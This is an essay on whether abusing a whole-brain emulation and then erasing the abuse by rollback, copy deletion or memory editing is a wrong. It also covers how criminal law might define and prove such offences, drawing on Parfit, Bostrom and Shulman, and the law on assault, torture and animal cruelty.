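# Prosecuting the Abuse of Emulated Minds Whose Memories Were Erased

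## Emulated minds, and how a host could erase what it did to them

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a person's brain as software. Researchers would scan the brain in very fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run the model. If the model were good enough, the result would be a mind with that person's memories and character. Such a mind is called an emulation, or emulated mind, and the person or organisation that controls the computer is its host.

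A host could mistreat an emulation and then restore a copy saved before the mistreatment began, which nobody can do to a human being. The victim would remember nothing, and the machine might hold no evidence. No country has laws, records or inspectors to deal with this, and few scholars have written about it directly. The closest sources are the literature on emulation, philosophical work on forgotten pain, criminal cases whose victims had no memory of the crime, and cryptographic work on record-keeping.

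*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the original, and an emulation only if it does so by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. If a friend asked it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, whereas a true emulation would find the actual memory or report that it had none.

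By late 2026 nobody has emulated a human being, or even a mouse. Basic models cover nearly all the neurons of a worm and of a fruit fly. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that the fly model the company Eon Systems showed in March walks and grooms in a simulated body but cannot form memories, so a host would have none to erase. *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (Allen Institute, May 2026) estimates that a full fly or zebrafish emulation is three to eight years away and a human one a few decades away.

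### What a host would control

Because an emulation is software, its state at any moment is a very long list of numbers that record the strength of every connection, the condition of every neuron, and whatever else the model tracks. A host can save that list as a snapshot and later load it to restart the emulation from exactly that moment. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes for each neuron of a mouse. At that rate, a snapshot of a human brain's 86 billion neurons would take up 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), though this is only a rough guess, since nobody knows how much detail a human emulation would need. Snapshots of that size cost money to keep, so even an honest host would delete most of them.

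A snapshot also makes it possible to copy a mind. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole brain emulation*, an early roadmap for the field, expected copyable brains to change the economy and backup copies to offer individuals a kind of digital immortality. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that copies would cost little to make and would then diverge. Each continuous run from a snapshot is a branch. Two branches from one snapshot share all the memories formed before it was taken and no later ones.

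The host also controls how fast the emulation runs. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so a computer that runs the same mind through the same events in half the time produces the same experience. A faster run would therefore shorten an ordeal for people outside but not for the emulation.

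According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, an emulated brain would need a simulated body and surroundings to work properly. The host supplies both, including any clocks the emulation sees, and every message the emulation sends out passes through the host's machine. Bostrom and Shulman warn that digital minds could be "helplessly and invisibly created, imprisoned, severely mistreated", all within a computer. *Sims and Vulnerability* notes that this kind of vulnerability has received less attention than other ethical questions about emulation.

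Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, illustrate these powers with Emma, an emulation that a fictional company called OpenMind builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. OpenMind regularly erases her memory so that she cannot form subversive plans, even when she has behaved as it wished. Because sleep is expensive, it returns her to an earlier, fresher state instead. It finds her most productive at office work when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. One stage of her testing lasts about ten million subjective years but just under two years of ordinary time. OpenMind does all this for safety and productivity, with no intent to be cruel, but an abusive host would need few, if any, other tools.

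### Three ways to remove an experience

The simplest method is a rollback, in which the host stops the emulation and restarts it from an earlier snapshot. This leaves less behind than human amnesia does. The victim of a drugging may keep a bruise, or a fear of a particular street. A rolled-back emulation is identical to the snapshot, so it keeps no mood or reflex from the lost hours. Other copies know nothing either, unless the host made one during those hours and kept it, or the victim got word to somebody outside. The machine may still hold traces, such as a snapshot from the end of those hours, data not yet overwritten, or a record of processor time, but the host controls the machine and can delete them.

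A rollback can also be harmless. The Oxford philosopher Anders Sandberg, in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, imagines an emulation that risks its life, dies and comes back from a backup "minus the memories since last backup". He calls this a partial death and thinks it may not be as bad as ordinary death.

A rollback erases everything since the saved copy, including the day's work. A host that wanted to keep the work, or to remove on Friday something it did on Monday, would have to edit out one memory and leave the rest alone. This is much harder than a rollback, which needs only a good copy, because somebody has to know which connections carry the memory. Zanichelli and colleagues count inferring function from structure among the field's unsolved problems. Bradley and Saad imagine software that alters Emma's parameters until an unwanted pattern of thought disappears and the desirable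 parts of her mind remain. A cruder edit would probably leave traces, perhaps a dislike that the victim cannot explain or a later memory that refers to the missing one. The host would also have to edit every copy it made between the abuse and the edit, because those copies would still remember. The edit puts the emulation in a state that it could not have reached just by running, and an expert might notice the jump if somebody had kept the states before and after it.

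The host can also leave the original alone, start a second copy from a snapshot, abuse that copy and delete it. The economist Robin Hanson calls a copy made for a short task and then ended a spur. In Bradley and Saad's story spurs are routine, and Emma's exist just long enough to solve part of a problem and report the answer. Once the abused copy is deleted, there is no victim left to question. The original never had the experience, has no gap in its day and was probably working throughout. The machine may show that a second emulation ran for a while, but nobody outside knew of that copy, so nobody will miss it. Cision's *Can software suffer?*, a publisher's release on Sandberg's work, presents several questions about emulation as open, including what follows when someone "kills" one version and leaves others running.

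Deletion and rollback may involve exactly the same computation. In both, the host runs a branch from a snapshot and then destroys the branch's final state. The only difference is whether another copy was running in the meantime. A law that forbade only one of them would be easy to evade.

Whichever method the host uses, the stretch of experience that disappears from every surviving copy is the erased interval.

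### The 09:00 example

For example, a company might host an emulated worker who does office tasks for it. At 09:00 the company saves a snapshot of the worker. It then runs the worker at 100 times human speed for six minutes, which the worker experiences as ten hours, and abuses the worker throughout. At 09:06 the company stops the run and restores the snapshot. The worker resumes the thought interrupted at 09:00, with no memory of the abuse.

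If a single copy lived through Emma's ten million years in sequence, she ran more than five million times faster than ordinary time, and ten hours at that speed would take about seven thousandths of a second. Even at a hundredfold speed, a host could repeat ten hours of abuse eighty times in an eight-hour working day, for a total of 800 hours, and the worker would experience each run as the first. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, so on their view the eighty runs would add up even if they were identical.

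The worker's only clue is the missing six minutes, and the host could hide even that because it sets the clock in the worker's simulated office. If anybody noticed a difference, the host could blame maintenance.

Most prosecutions for abuse need somebody to complain, but this worker does not remember the abuse. The worker would honestly tell police that nothing had happened, and the defence could call the worker as a witness for the host. An examiner would find no injury, because the host restored the worker to exactly the 09:00 state. Nobody else was present, and if other emulations had shared the simulated room, the host could have rolled them back as well. The room, which would ordinarily be the crime scene, was data in the computer's working memory, and the machine may have overwritten it by 09:07.

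Some evidence outside the worker might survive, such as a log entry, a record of the electricity that the extra computing used, or an employee who knew. The host would control most of this evidence too.

### Whether an emulation could suffer

This matters only if the emulation was conscious during the ten hours. If emulations can feel pain, a further question is whether pain that nobody remembers is still a wrong.

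Sandberg assumes, as a precaution, that emulations can suffer. He told Live Science that he expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it, so he would rather be safe than sorry. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for animals, under which, if it is cruel to pinch a living mouse's tail, pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail comes from the same cruel impulse. Sandberg also holds that a suffering human emulation is as bad as a suffering human, and that people who doubt emulations feel anything should still assume they do.

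Bostrom and Shulman go further, though they put their propositions forward "very tentatively". They hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, because mental states depend on the computations a system carries out, and silicon could carry them out as well as living tissue. They also propose a principle of substrate non-discrimination, under which what a being is made of has no bearing on its moral status. A silicon mind that works as a living one does, and has the same experiences, therefore counts for just as much. The principle means nobody may discount an emulation's pain because it occurs in silicon. Whether an emulation feels pain at all depends on the claim about computation, which is the main point of dispute.

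For support they cite the philosopher David Chalmers (2014), who in *Mind Uploading* imagines surgeons replacing a person's brain bit by bit with electronic parts that do the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, so consciousness either vanishes at one particular replacement, fades while the person goes on insisting that all is well, or stays. Chalmers thinks the last possibility is the most plausible, in which case a brain made entirely of such parts can be conscious.

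The main doubt is that an emulation's behaviour may not show whether it is conscious. In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson summarises a philosophy paper's objection that nobody knows much about which things are conscious. The objection assumes that two creatures could behave exactly alike and only one of them be conscious. Sandberg would like to ask a human emulation whether it is in pain, and expects to learn something from the answer, but on this objection a copy that felt nothing would also say yes. In *Can Computers Think?*, the philosopher John Searle, whose view Bostrom and Shulman reject by name, argues that a program, which only moves symbols about by rule, is not enough for a mind. If it were, he observes, a computer built of old beer cans and powered by windmills would have a mind as soon as it ran the right program.

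*Biostasis*, a review of research on preserving and reviving people, describes a position between these two. Some of those who doubt that computation is enough think an emulation would need the same causal interactions between its parts as a living brain has. That might take neuromorphic hardware, meaning chips whose physical circuits imitate neurons. If they are right, whether the worker suffers or feels nothing depends on the kind of machine it runs on.

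The model's fidelity also matters. In September 2026 Google Research and its partners published a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes as the largest brain map to date. Hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games, and at least one onlooker worried that the hobbyists were torturing the flies. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". He also pointed out that a wiring map leaves out a lot, including the exact strength and delay of each connection.

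The claim that emulations can suffer is a working assumption, and it is strongest for a close copy of a human brain. When such a copy says that something hurts, it does so for the same internal reasons as the person it came from, and people have little other evidence that anyone else feels pain. This evidence is not proof. A legislature may be justified in passing a statute as a precaution, but a jury would need proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular emulated worker felt something, so the legislature would have to settle in advance whether emulations can suffer.

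No legislature has done so. No law now protects emulations as such, and it is undecided whether they could ever count as legal persons. A court today would probably treat the worker as data on the host's computer, and laws against hacking are of little use against someone who controls the computer. The Gizmodo writer once proposed seven rights for conscious emulations, among them rights against unwanted shutdown, experiments and tampering with one's code. The list does not include a right to keep one's memories or to have a record of what a host has done.

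## Whether suffering that is later erased is still a wrong

Suppose the emulated worker in the 09:00 example was conscious, and its ten hours of abuse hurt as much as they would have hurt a human. The host might argue that it did nothing wrong, because the restored worker is no worse off than it was at 09:00. Philosophers have discussed much the same argument about patients who feel pain during an operation and then forget it, and about people attacked while unconscious. Most of these philosophers were not thinking about emulations, and their conclusions apply only in part.

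### Pain that nobody remembers

The simplest answer to the host is that pain is bad because of what it is like while it lasts. Forgetting the pain afterward cannot change what it was like, so it cannot make the pain any less bad, although it can prevent later harm such as nightmares.

An example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) supports the view that pain matters even if its victim will not remember it. A man who knows he is about to die learns that his death will be painful. He will not live to remember the pain, yet the news gives him a reason for concern. Anyone who thinks pain matters only if its victim remembers it would have to tell him that he has nothing to worry about.

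Conscious Entities (2013), a blog on the philosophy of mind, gives the simplest version of the opposing argument. If I have completely forgotten a pain, my mind is in exactly the state it would be in if the pain had never happened, so there is no difference left to worry about. The argument is strongest for emulations, because a rollback puts the restored worker in exactly that state, while a human being usually keeps some trace of the pain. But the argument compares only how things stand afterwards. The two histories differ between 09:00 and 09:06, because in one of them somebody was in pain for ten hours. Ignoring that difference means accepting that an event stops mattering once it has left no trace, which would also apply to a murder that left no evidence and no mourners.

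The blog also concedes that counting forgotten pain raises awkward questions. Memory is fallible, so people may have suffered many pains that they ought to worry about but don't know of. They might also remember pain that never happened. If pain is bad when somebody feels it, a false memory of pain is bad only because of the distress it causes now. That would matter if somebody edited an emulation to remember abuse that never took place.

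### Parfit's painful operation

In Parfit's best-known example on this subject, he imagines that he is in hospital for perfectly safe but very painful surgery. The surgeon needs his co-operation, so he cannot have an anaesthetic, but afterwards a drug removes his memory of the last few hours. He wakes up, unable to remember going to sleep, and asks the nurse whether he has had the operation yet. She knows the facts about two patients but not which of them he is. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit would be greatly relieved to learn that he had already suffered for ten hours, and he thinks most people would prefer this too.

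The example suggests that expecting to forget a pain does not remove the reason to fear it, since the patient who still has an hour to face dreads it even though he knows he will not remember it. A host might instead take the example as evidence that forgotten pain hardly counts, because ten hours of past pain seem better than one hour still to come. But the patient forgets the pain in both cases, which differ only in how long it lasts and whether it is over, so forgetting does not explain why one seems better.

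Parfit explains that he added the drug to make the comparison fair, because a patient could remember the past pain but not the future one. He then gives a version without amnesia. The patient remembers a long period of pain yesterday, but does not know whether it lasted five hours and is over, or lasted two hours with another hour to come today. Parfit again prefers the five hours. If this preference showed that past pain is not bad, it would show the same about pain that people remember, and no abuse would be bad once it had stopped. Parfit describes the preference as one for a life with more hours of pain, so he still counts those hours.

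The preference for pain to be in the past may not be a guide to anything. The blog Philosophy Etc (2007) points out that nobody can move a pain into the past, so no real choice could reveal such a preference or distinguish it from simple relief. It asks whether anyone could reasonably choose to have a pain made worse and shifted into the past if some impossible means, such as time travel, allowed it. *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* defends the stronger view that such preferences are neither rational nor irrational. If that is right, the patient's relief is poor evidence of how bad the ten hours were.

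The preference is also less stable than Parfit expected. In *What's Going On With Parfit's Surgery Cases?*, Weijers (2019) put the example to 91 students, and 71% preferred the ten forgotten hours of pain yesterday. When he reduced the story to a choice between ten hours of pain yesterday and one hour today, both forgotten, only 28% of 79 students chose the ten hours. Replacing ten hours with five made almost no difference. Weijers concludes that a promise of forgetting makes past pain seem as though it had never happened. His figures do not support this very well, because the reduced version included the same promise and most students chose the hour today. They seem to have counted the forgotten hours as real pain.

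The result was clearer when he asked about someone else's suffering. Of 100 respondents in an online survey, 91% would rather their mother suffered for one hour later today than that she had suffered for ten hours yesterday. The samples are small and the answers change with the wording. Still, a judge or juror would be in much the same position as those respondents, having to decide how much another person had suffered without sharing the patient's relief that the pain was over.

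The host also cannot rely on how things look at 09:07, because all ten hours lay ahead when it decided to abuse the worker at 09:00. If the host had told the worker its plan, the worker would have had the same reason for dread as the patient whose operation is later today.

Parfit mentions one kind of amnesia that might remove this reason. Some writers think that I need not be concerned about a painful episode if I will have no memories during it and no memory of it afterwards. For them, he writes, a "double dose of amnesia" is as good as an anaesthetic, a claim he calls controversial. The claim would not cover the 09:00 worker, who had all its memories throughout the abuse, though a host could try to meet the condition by erasing a copy's memories before abusing it. Even then, the claim is only that the original worker need not fear the pain as its own, and the copy would still feel it.

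### Waking up during surgery

Doctors already have to decide how much it helps a patient to forget suffering. General anaesthesia usually combines drugs that make the patient unconscious, drugs that reduce pain (analgesics) and drugs that stop memories from forming (amnestics). Occasionally a patient becomes aware during an operation, and an anaesthetist who notices can give a drug to prevent the patient from remembering it.

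The philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1978 paper *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* discusses drugs that remove the memory of pain but not the pain itself. A prominent anaesthetist told Dennett that when doctors thought a patient might have been awake, they sometimes gave an amnestic called scopolamine "to get us off the hook", and that it did not always work. The drug may spare the patient a terrible memory, but it also prevents a complaint. A host that restored an emulated mind from a snapshot after an accident could be trying to do either, and the computation would be the same.

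In 2014 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* ran a debate on the subject between the philosopher Walter Glannon and several critics. Glannon thinks an anaesthetist who notices a patient waking may block the memory, because it can do lasting psychological damage. But he does not think this makes the pain harmless. He thinks the important kind of consciousness is phenomenal consciousness, meaning how an experience feels, and a patient who feels pain during surgery can be harmed by it while it lasts. Much of the suffering, however, comes from the emotional response to pain, including fear of more, and a patient who does not remember one episode will not fear the next.

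In *The harm of intraoperative awareness*, Levy (2014) suggests that access consciousness may matter more than how an experience feels. Information is access conscious when a person is aware of it and, typically, can report it. Levy's example is pain asymbolia, in which people feel pain but do not mind it. This suggests that the harm of pain does not depend only on how it feels. In *Intraoperative awareness*, Glannon (2014) replies that a sedative such as midazolam may calm patients in a similar way, but that this does not show that they feel no pain.

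Neither of them was writing about software, but their disagreement bears on the worry that an emulation might behave like a person and feel nothing. Access consciousness concerns how a mind uses information, for example whether the information reaches the parts that plan and speak. An expert with access to a running emulation could in principle check this, but nobody knows how to check for feeling. If Levy is right, much of the harm would depend on something a court could investigate.

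The other relevant reply came from Andrew Davidson, and *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics* (Salis and Brenna, 2022) gives his two main points. The first is that complete amnesia occurs in real life, since infants and some patients with dementia cannot form long-term memories. The second is that doctors already accept some pain when the patient will not remember it. Patients under conscious sedation, which doctors may use to set a broken bone, are drowsy, may wince or cry out, and soon afterwards cannot recall doing so.

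Conscious sedation is probably the best evidence that memory matters a lot in practice. It does not help the host much, because the pain is limited and the patient agrees to the procedure and benefits from it. Davidson's other examples weaken the host's case. Few people would say that someone may freely hurt a patient with dementia because the patient will have forgotten by the evening.

Salis and Brenna offer a more careful version of the view that harm lies largely in memory. They use "phenomenal pain" for the immediate physical experience, such as the sting of an injection. "Abstract pain" is everything else about a painful experience, including the memory of it and later changes in thought and behaviour, such as avoiding injections. Analgesics treat phenomenal pain, and amnestics prevent abstract pain. Either kind becomes a harm only above a threshold that varies with the person and the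 circumstances and that nobody can state exactly. They define harm as a lasting fall in a person's wellbeing below what a rational individual would find reasonably acceptable.

Phenomenal pain can do lasting harm through the body. Severe pain raises blood pressure, which can cause a stroke, and it can slow the healing of wounds or lead to chronic pain. Salis and Brenna note that doctors could conceivably treat each of these effects without treating the pain itself, which might then cause no direct harm. A rollback would undo all of these effects at once, because it restores the emulation's simulated body along with its memories. A host could therefore argue that on their definition the ten hours did no harm.

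Salis and Brenna do not draw such a conclusion. As far as they know, nobody practises amnesia without any pain relief, and they think this is right. They hold that professionals who expect a patient to suffer severe pain must relieve it with the means they have, and that reducing the remaining pain is still an ethical duty once the bodily dangers are under control. The host's argument also depends on measuring the harm from 09:07. The wellbeing of the branch that ran from 09:00 stayed below any acceptable level from the start of the abuse until the branch ended.

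### Why a rollback is more than forgetting

The amnestics that doctors use interfere with memories as they form, and Salis and Brenna note that no existing drug can erase a memory after it has formed. A sedated patient may lose each minute soon after it passes, and so have little chance to build up dread. The 09:00 worker, however, remembered the first hour throughout the other nine and could expect the tenth to be like the ninth. In Salis and Brenna's terms, it suffered abstract pain as well as phenomenal pain, and the rollback came too late to prevent either.

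Existing drugs can also leave implicit memory, which affects behaviour even though the person cannot recall anything. Shepherd's *Minimizing harm via psychological intervention*, another contribution to the 2014 debate, recommends telling patients beforehand that they might wake and what to expect, partly because this could reduce the harm that usually follows. Such a warning would help a rolled-back emulation only if it was given before the snapshot was taken. The worker could not learn from one run how to bear the next, however often the host abused it.

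The most important difference is what happens to the mind that suffered. A patient who forgets an operation is the same living person, with the same brain, before, during and after the pain. In the 09:00 example, the host discards the worker's 09:06 state and restarts the worker from the 09:00 state, so nothing develops from the 09:06 state. It is therefore not obvious that anybody has forgotten anything. One could equally say that the mind that suffered has ended and an earlier version has replaced it.

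The answer depends on what makes someone the same person over time. In *The unimportance of identity*, Parfit discusses an imaginary machine that scans a person on Earth and builds an exact copy on Mars. Some people think the traveller wakes up on Mars, while others think the person who wakes up is a mere replica. Parfit explains the disagreement by distinguishing being exactly alike from being one and the same. Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike and still be two balls. The restored worker is exactly like the worker at 09:00, but that does not settle whether it is the same person who was suffering at 09:05.

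Many philosophers hold that a later person is the same as an earlier one if the earlier one's memory and character continue in the later one. The restored worker and the worker who suffered both continue from the 09:00 state, but neither continues from the other. If one person can live through the ten subjective hours and then resume from the 09:00 state, the worker has lost those hours, which is close to forgetting them. Some defenders of this view, however, say that a person cannot continue along two separate lines. If so, the worker who suffered may have been a distinct person who existed for ten subjective hours, in which case the host killed that person at 09:06.

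Parfit's own answer is that what matters is how much of a person's memory and character carries on, rather than identity, and this comes in degrees. After ten hours of abuse, the worker still shared almost everything with the snapshot, so restoring it would cause a real but small loss. This is close to Sandberg's description of returning to a backup as a partial death. The loss would grow with the length of the branch. At 100 times human speed, a branch could live through twenty subjective years in 73 days, and might make friends and change its mind about most things. Restoring the original snapshot would then destroy nearly as much as an ordinary death.

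For people who tie identity to a physical thing, the answer may depend on the hardware. If the emulation is in some sense the computer, restoring the snapshot on the same machine would leave the same individual, who suffered and then forgot, but restoring it on a different machine would replace that individual with another. It is hard to believe that the choice of machine could matter so much. Others believe that identity is a further fact, such as the presence of a soul, beyond any physical or mental facts. They would have to say that a rollback might end somebody's existence, and that no examination of the computer could show whether it had.

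Bostrom and Shulman think an emulation of a human can count as that human's survival, much like waking from a coma. They also think moving a mind from one computer to another can satisfy its interest in surviving, and need not be objectionable if the mind consents. These views make it easier to accept that the restored worker is the worker of 09:00. They don't show that the mind that existed at 09:06 survived, because the host did not move that mind anywhere.

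### Whether repetition multiplies the suffering

The 09:00 host could fit eighty erased runs into a working day. People disagree about whether that would cause eighty times as much suffering as one run.

Bostrom and Shulman think that running the same computation twice produces twice as much experience as running it once. They add in a footnote that the two runs must be independent, though they may be on the same computer. The additional experience then has exactly the same character as the first. The argument that pain is bad when somebody feels it also supports counting both runs, because a run on Monday does not make an identical run on Tuesday hurt less.

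The opposing view, which philosophers sometimes call unification, is that two runs alike in every detail contain a single experience that occurs twice. A thousand exact repeats would then be no worse than one. One reason to accept this is that the worker could not tell from the experience whether it was in the first run or the thousandth. Another is that some computers carry out every step on three processors at once to catch errors, and it seems odd to say that a mind suffers three times as much on such a machine as on an ordinary one. Bostrom and Shulman count only independent implementations, which leaves open whether three processors working in step are independent.

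But Unification is hard to accept, because it implies that after the first run, a host could repeat the same cruelty as often as it liked without making anything worse. And if the universe is large enough for every possible experience to occur somewhere, preventing a particular pain would never reduce the number of different pains, so preventing any pain would seem pointless.

In most cases a court could avoid deciding whether identical runs count separately. The worker and its abuser would respond to each other, so any small difference in what the host did, or any random element in the model, would make the runs diverge, and both sides agree that different experiences count separately. The dispute matters when a host repeats exactly the same inputs. It also matters when an investigator wants to replay a stored branch to find out what happened, since on Bostrom and Shulman's view the replay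 would make the victim suffer again.

Even if every run adds the same quantity of experience, a thousand runs need not be exactly a thousand times as bad. Bostrom and Shulman's claim is about the quantity of experience, other things equal, and not about how badness adds up. Over eighty separate ten-hour runs, the worker would never reach the despair of the second week of 800 continuous hours, but it would never get used to anything either, so every run would come as a fresh shock. It is not clear which is worse.

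People's intuitions about such totals are unreliable. In Weijers's surveys, 84% of students preferred five hours of pain yesterday to two hours yesterday plus one today, but only 28% preferred five hours yesterday to a single hour today. He suspects that people count episodes because they have little feeling for the number of hours, and he thinks this is irrational. Jurors who do the same might treat one 800-hour run as a single offence and eighty short runs as eighty offences.

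### Wrongs that do no harm

The case against the host has so far rested on suffering, but criminal law does not always require it, and some philosophers argue that a person can be seriously wronged without being harmed.

In *The Wrongness of Rape*, Gardner and Shute (2000) imagine a rape whose victim is unconscious, has no injury and never finds out. The rapist tells nobody and dies in an unrelated accident as he leaves. Gardner and Shute define harm as a worsening of somebody's prospects, so they regard the pain of competent dentistry as harmless. By that definition this rape does no harm, but they are certain that it is a grave wrong. They call it the pure case because it contains only the wrong.

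Gardner and Shute's main argument starts from victims who know they were raped. Many of them feel violated, and Gardner and Shute insist that they have good reason to. But if the wrong consisted in the victim's distress, she would have nothing to be distressed about, and her reaction would be irrational. There must already be a wrong for her to react to. For Gardner and Shute, the wrong is that the rapist treats a person as a thing for his use, an idea they take from Kant. They compare this to an estate agent who has the keys to a house, takes some old clothes from the attic while the owner is away, and gives them to a charity shop. The agent has violated the owner's rights even though the owner had forgotten the clothes and never misses them.

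The 09:00 worker has a stronger complaint than the victim in the pure case, because it was awake and in pain for ten hours. Gardner and Shute's argument would still apply without pain, for example if a host did something to an emulation's simulated body while the emulation was unconscious and then restored a snapshot. The argument also explains why a rolled-back emulation that learned the truth years later could reasonably be angry about an event it did not remember.

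The most direct objection is that the pure case is not harmless. *Rethinking the Wrong of Rape* (2021) argues that Gardner and Shute rely on an outdated idea of trauma, in which everything apart from physical injury depends on how the victim judges what happened to her. Extreme stress can alter brain circuits that respond to threats below the level of awareness, and a victim may then be easily startled, sleep badly or panic without knowing why. The paper calls this threat-circuitry harm. The objection is serious for people who are drugged or asleep, although some of its evidence comes from experiments in which participants were shown threatening images too briefly to notice them, and deep unconsciousness may be different. It has less force for emulations, because a rollback restores the threat circuits along with everything else. An emulation could therefore be the first victim in a truly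 pure case.

Other critics attack the explanation. Daniel Statman points out that a medical student who crept into a woman's room and examined her face while she was unconscious would also be using her, and that "use" does not explain why rape is so much worse. He and Victor Tadros warn against basing a theory on a rare exception. Tadros, writing about domestic abuse, accepts that abuse may occasionally cause no trauma, but denies that this makes trauma less central to what is wrong with it. With emulations, however, the exception could become the usual case, since a host could erase the trauma every time. Gardner later defended the example as a way of working out what could justify such strong feelings about rape, though he put less weight on the idea of sheer use.

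John Stanton-Ife objects that Gardner and Shute tolerate some uses of a person when the person consents, so whether a use is wrong must depend partly on consent. A host could use this point to claim that the worker agreed to rollbacks when it took the job. Bostrom and Shulman doubt that informed consent reliably protects digital minds, even those as intelligent as a human adult, especially when someone has engineered the consent or made many copies of an unusually compliant individual.

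The harm principle, which many liberals accept, also raises a legal difficulty, because it lets the state forbid conduct only to prevent harm to others. Gardner and Shute reply that if the law left harmless rapes unpunished, there would be more rapes and more fear of them. Douglas Husak wonders how an act that never comes to light could affect how often others commit it. Spena thinks that Gardner and Shute's argument fails but that the principle can still cover these cases, because no rape is harmless when harm is properly understood. Husak's question is easier to answer for emulations. If the law excused abuse whenever the host erased it, every host would know how to abuse an emulation without being punished, and the exemption itself would lead to more suffering.

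On some theories of wellbeing, the restored worker can also be worse off without knowing it. Parfit describes a man who works for fifty years to save Venice, which a flood destroys after his death. On one version of the theory that a life goes well when the person's desires come true, his life went less well than people had believed. Parfit adds that people can have desires about their own forgotten past, such as the hope that they did not disgrace themselves while drunk the night before. The restored worker may likewise want not to have been abused during the missing six minutes, and that desire is unfulfilled. A hedonist, for whom only experience counts, would reject this reasoning but would still have to count all ten hours, because somebody experienced them.

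This also answers a host that blames the harm on whoever tells the worker. Being told can hurt, and Heyes finds that when people are assaulted while unconscious, the way others play the assault back to them afterwards can make it worse. But the worker would be distressed about something the host did.

### What holds on every view

On every view described above, the host wronged somebody between 09:00 and 09:06. Those who think most of the harm lies in memory can point to the dread that built up during the run, and Salis and Brenna would still require a doctor to relieve severe pain that the patient was going to forget. Someone could excuse the host only by believing both that pain matters only for its lasting effects and that an act is wrong only if it leaves somebody worse off. Anyone who believes both must also accept that secretly torturing a dying man is not wrong.

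A rollback is therefore no defence to the abuse. It can spare the restored worker the after-effects, but it does not undo the ten hours of abuse, and on some views of identity it also kills the worker who lived through them. A rollback may be a kindness in other circumstances, for instance if an emulation has been through a terrible accident and asks to be restored to the morning before.

A legislature could protect emulations without first deciding what personal identity is. It could forbid the abuse of whichever emulation is running at the time, and that emulation would be a victim whether or not it is the same person as the restored worker. Identity would still affect who may speak for the victim and how serious it is to end a branch.

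A court also would not have to settle whether exact repeats add to the suffering before counting them. The host decided to hurt somebody before each of the eighty runs in a working day, so even a person who thinks the last seventy-nine added no new experience can hold the host responsible for eighty decisions.

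## Defining the crimes: the abuse, the erasure and the missing record

A criminal code for emulations would probably need three offences: abusing an emulation, erasing its memories without consent or a good reason, and running or restoring it without keeping a record that outsiders can check. No country has enacted any of them, though existing crimes cover some of the same conduct.

An abuse offence would not be enough by itself. A prosecutor could not convict the host of abuse without showing what happened to the 09:00 worker before 09:06, however carefully the statute defined the offence. Erasure and a missing record should be easier to prove, because proving them does not require knowing what the worker went through.

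### Abuse, if emulations are persons

Suppose a legislature has declared that an emulation of a human being is a person in criminal law. The host then meets most of the elements of an ordinary assault, since it acted deliberately and the worker was in pain and had not consented. But legislators and judges defined these offences with biological bodies in mind. Battery in English law means applying unlawful force to another person, and the host only changed numbers in a computer, which made the worker feel a blow. A court could decide that the simulated body is the worker's body, because the worker has no other and feels pain through it. However, courts are reluctant to stretch a criminal statute against a defendant, so the legislature would do better to settle the point itself.

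American law may need less reinterpretation. The Model Penal Code, which many states have adopted in part, counts physical pain as bodily injury, and a person who deliberately causes it commits assault even without contact.

None of these offences requires the victim to remember anything. English courts ask whether bodily harm was more than "merely transient and trifling", and in 2003 the High Court held that a momentary loss of consciousness was enough. The fading of bruises has never been a defence to assault, so the host would have a weak defence in pointing out that the worker's simulated injuries had vanished by 09:07.

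Torture is a worse fit, for reasons unrelated to memory. The United Nations Convention against Torture defines it as the intentional infliction of severe physical or mental pain or suffering, for a purpose such as punishment or obtaining information, with the involvement of a public official. A private company that abused its worker out of cruelty would fall outside that definition. California's torture law covers private persons and does not require proof that the victim felt pain, so a jury would not have to decide whether the worker was conscious. But it requires a significant physical injury, so it would not cover pain that the host caused directly, without wounding the simulated body.

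The definition in the US federal torture statute comes close to requiring after-effects. It counts mental suffering as severe only if it involves "prolonged mental harm" from causes such as a threat of imminent death. A host that terrified the worker for ten hours of the worker's time and then restored the snapshot could argue that the harm was not prolonged, because it lasted only six minutes by an ordinary clock. An abuse statute for emulations should therefore measure suffering as it happens, in the victim's own time, and disregard what the host did to the memory afterwards.

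### Abuse, if emulations are property

If a legislature refused to treat emulations as persons, the best model would be the law on animal cruelty. Animals cannot testify and, in most countries, have no legal rights. The law generally treats them as property, but a court can still convict an owner of cruelty. In England and Wales, the Animal Welfare Act 2006 makes it an offence for a person to cause unnecessary suffering to an animal in human care if they knew, or ought to have known, that the act was likely to cause it. The offence does not depend on whether the animal remembers the suffering.

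The Act covers only vertebrates other than humans, so it does not apply to software. But ministers can add invertebrates if scientific evidence satisfies them that the creatures can feel pain or suffer. A similar power to add emulations would let a government protect them without deciding whether they are persons. It would also settle the question of consciousness once, before any trial.

This model has two serious weaknesses. It forbids only unnecessary suffering, so a host could argue that its tests had a useful purpose, as researchers do when they experiment on animals under licence. It also lets an owner destroy an animal humanely, so a host that abused an emulation could not be guilty of cruelty for painlessly deleting the branch at 09:06. That protection seems far too weak for a mind with a human's memories and plans, though it might be about right for an emulated mouse. Emulated mice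 would probably exist long before emulated people, and a cruelty law passed for them would at least give prosecutors something to use if human emulations arrived before the law was ready.

### Erasure as a crime of its own

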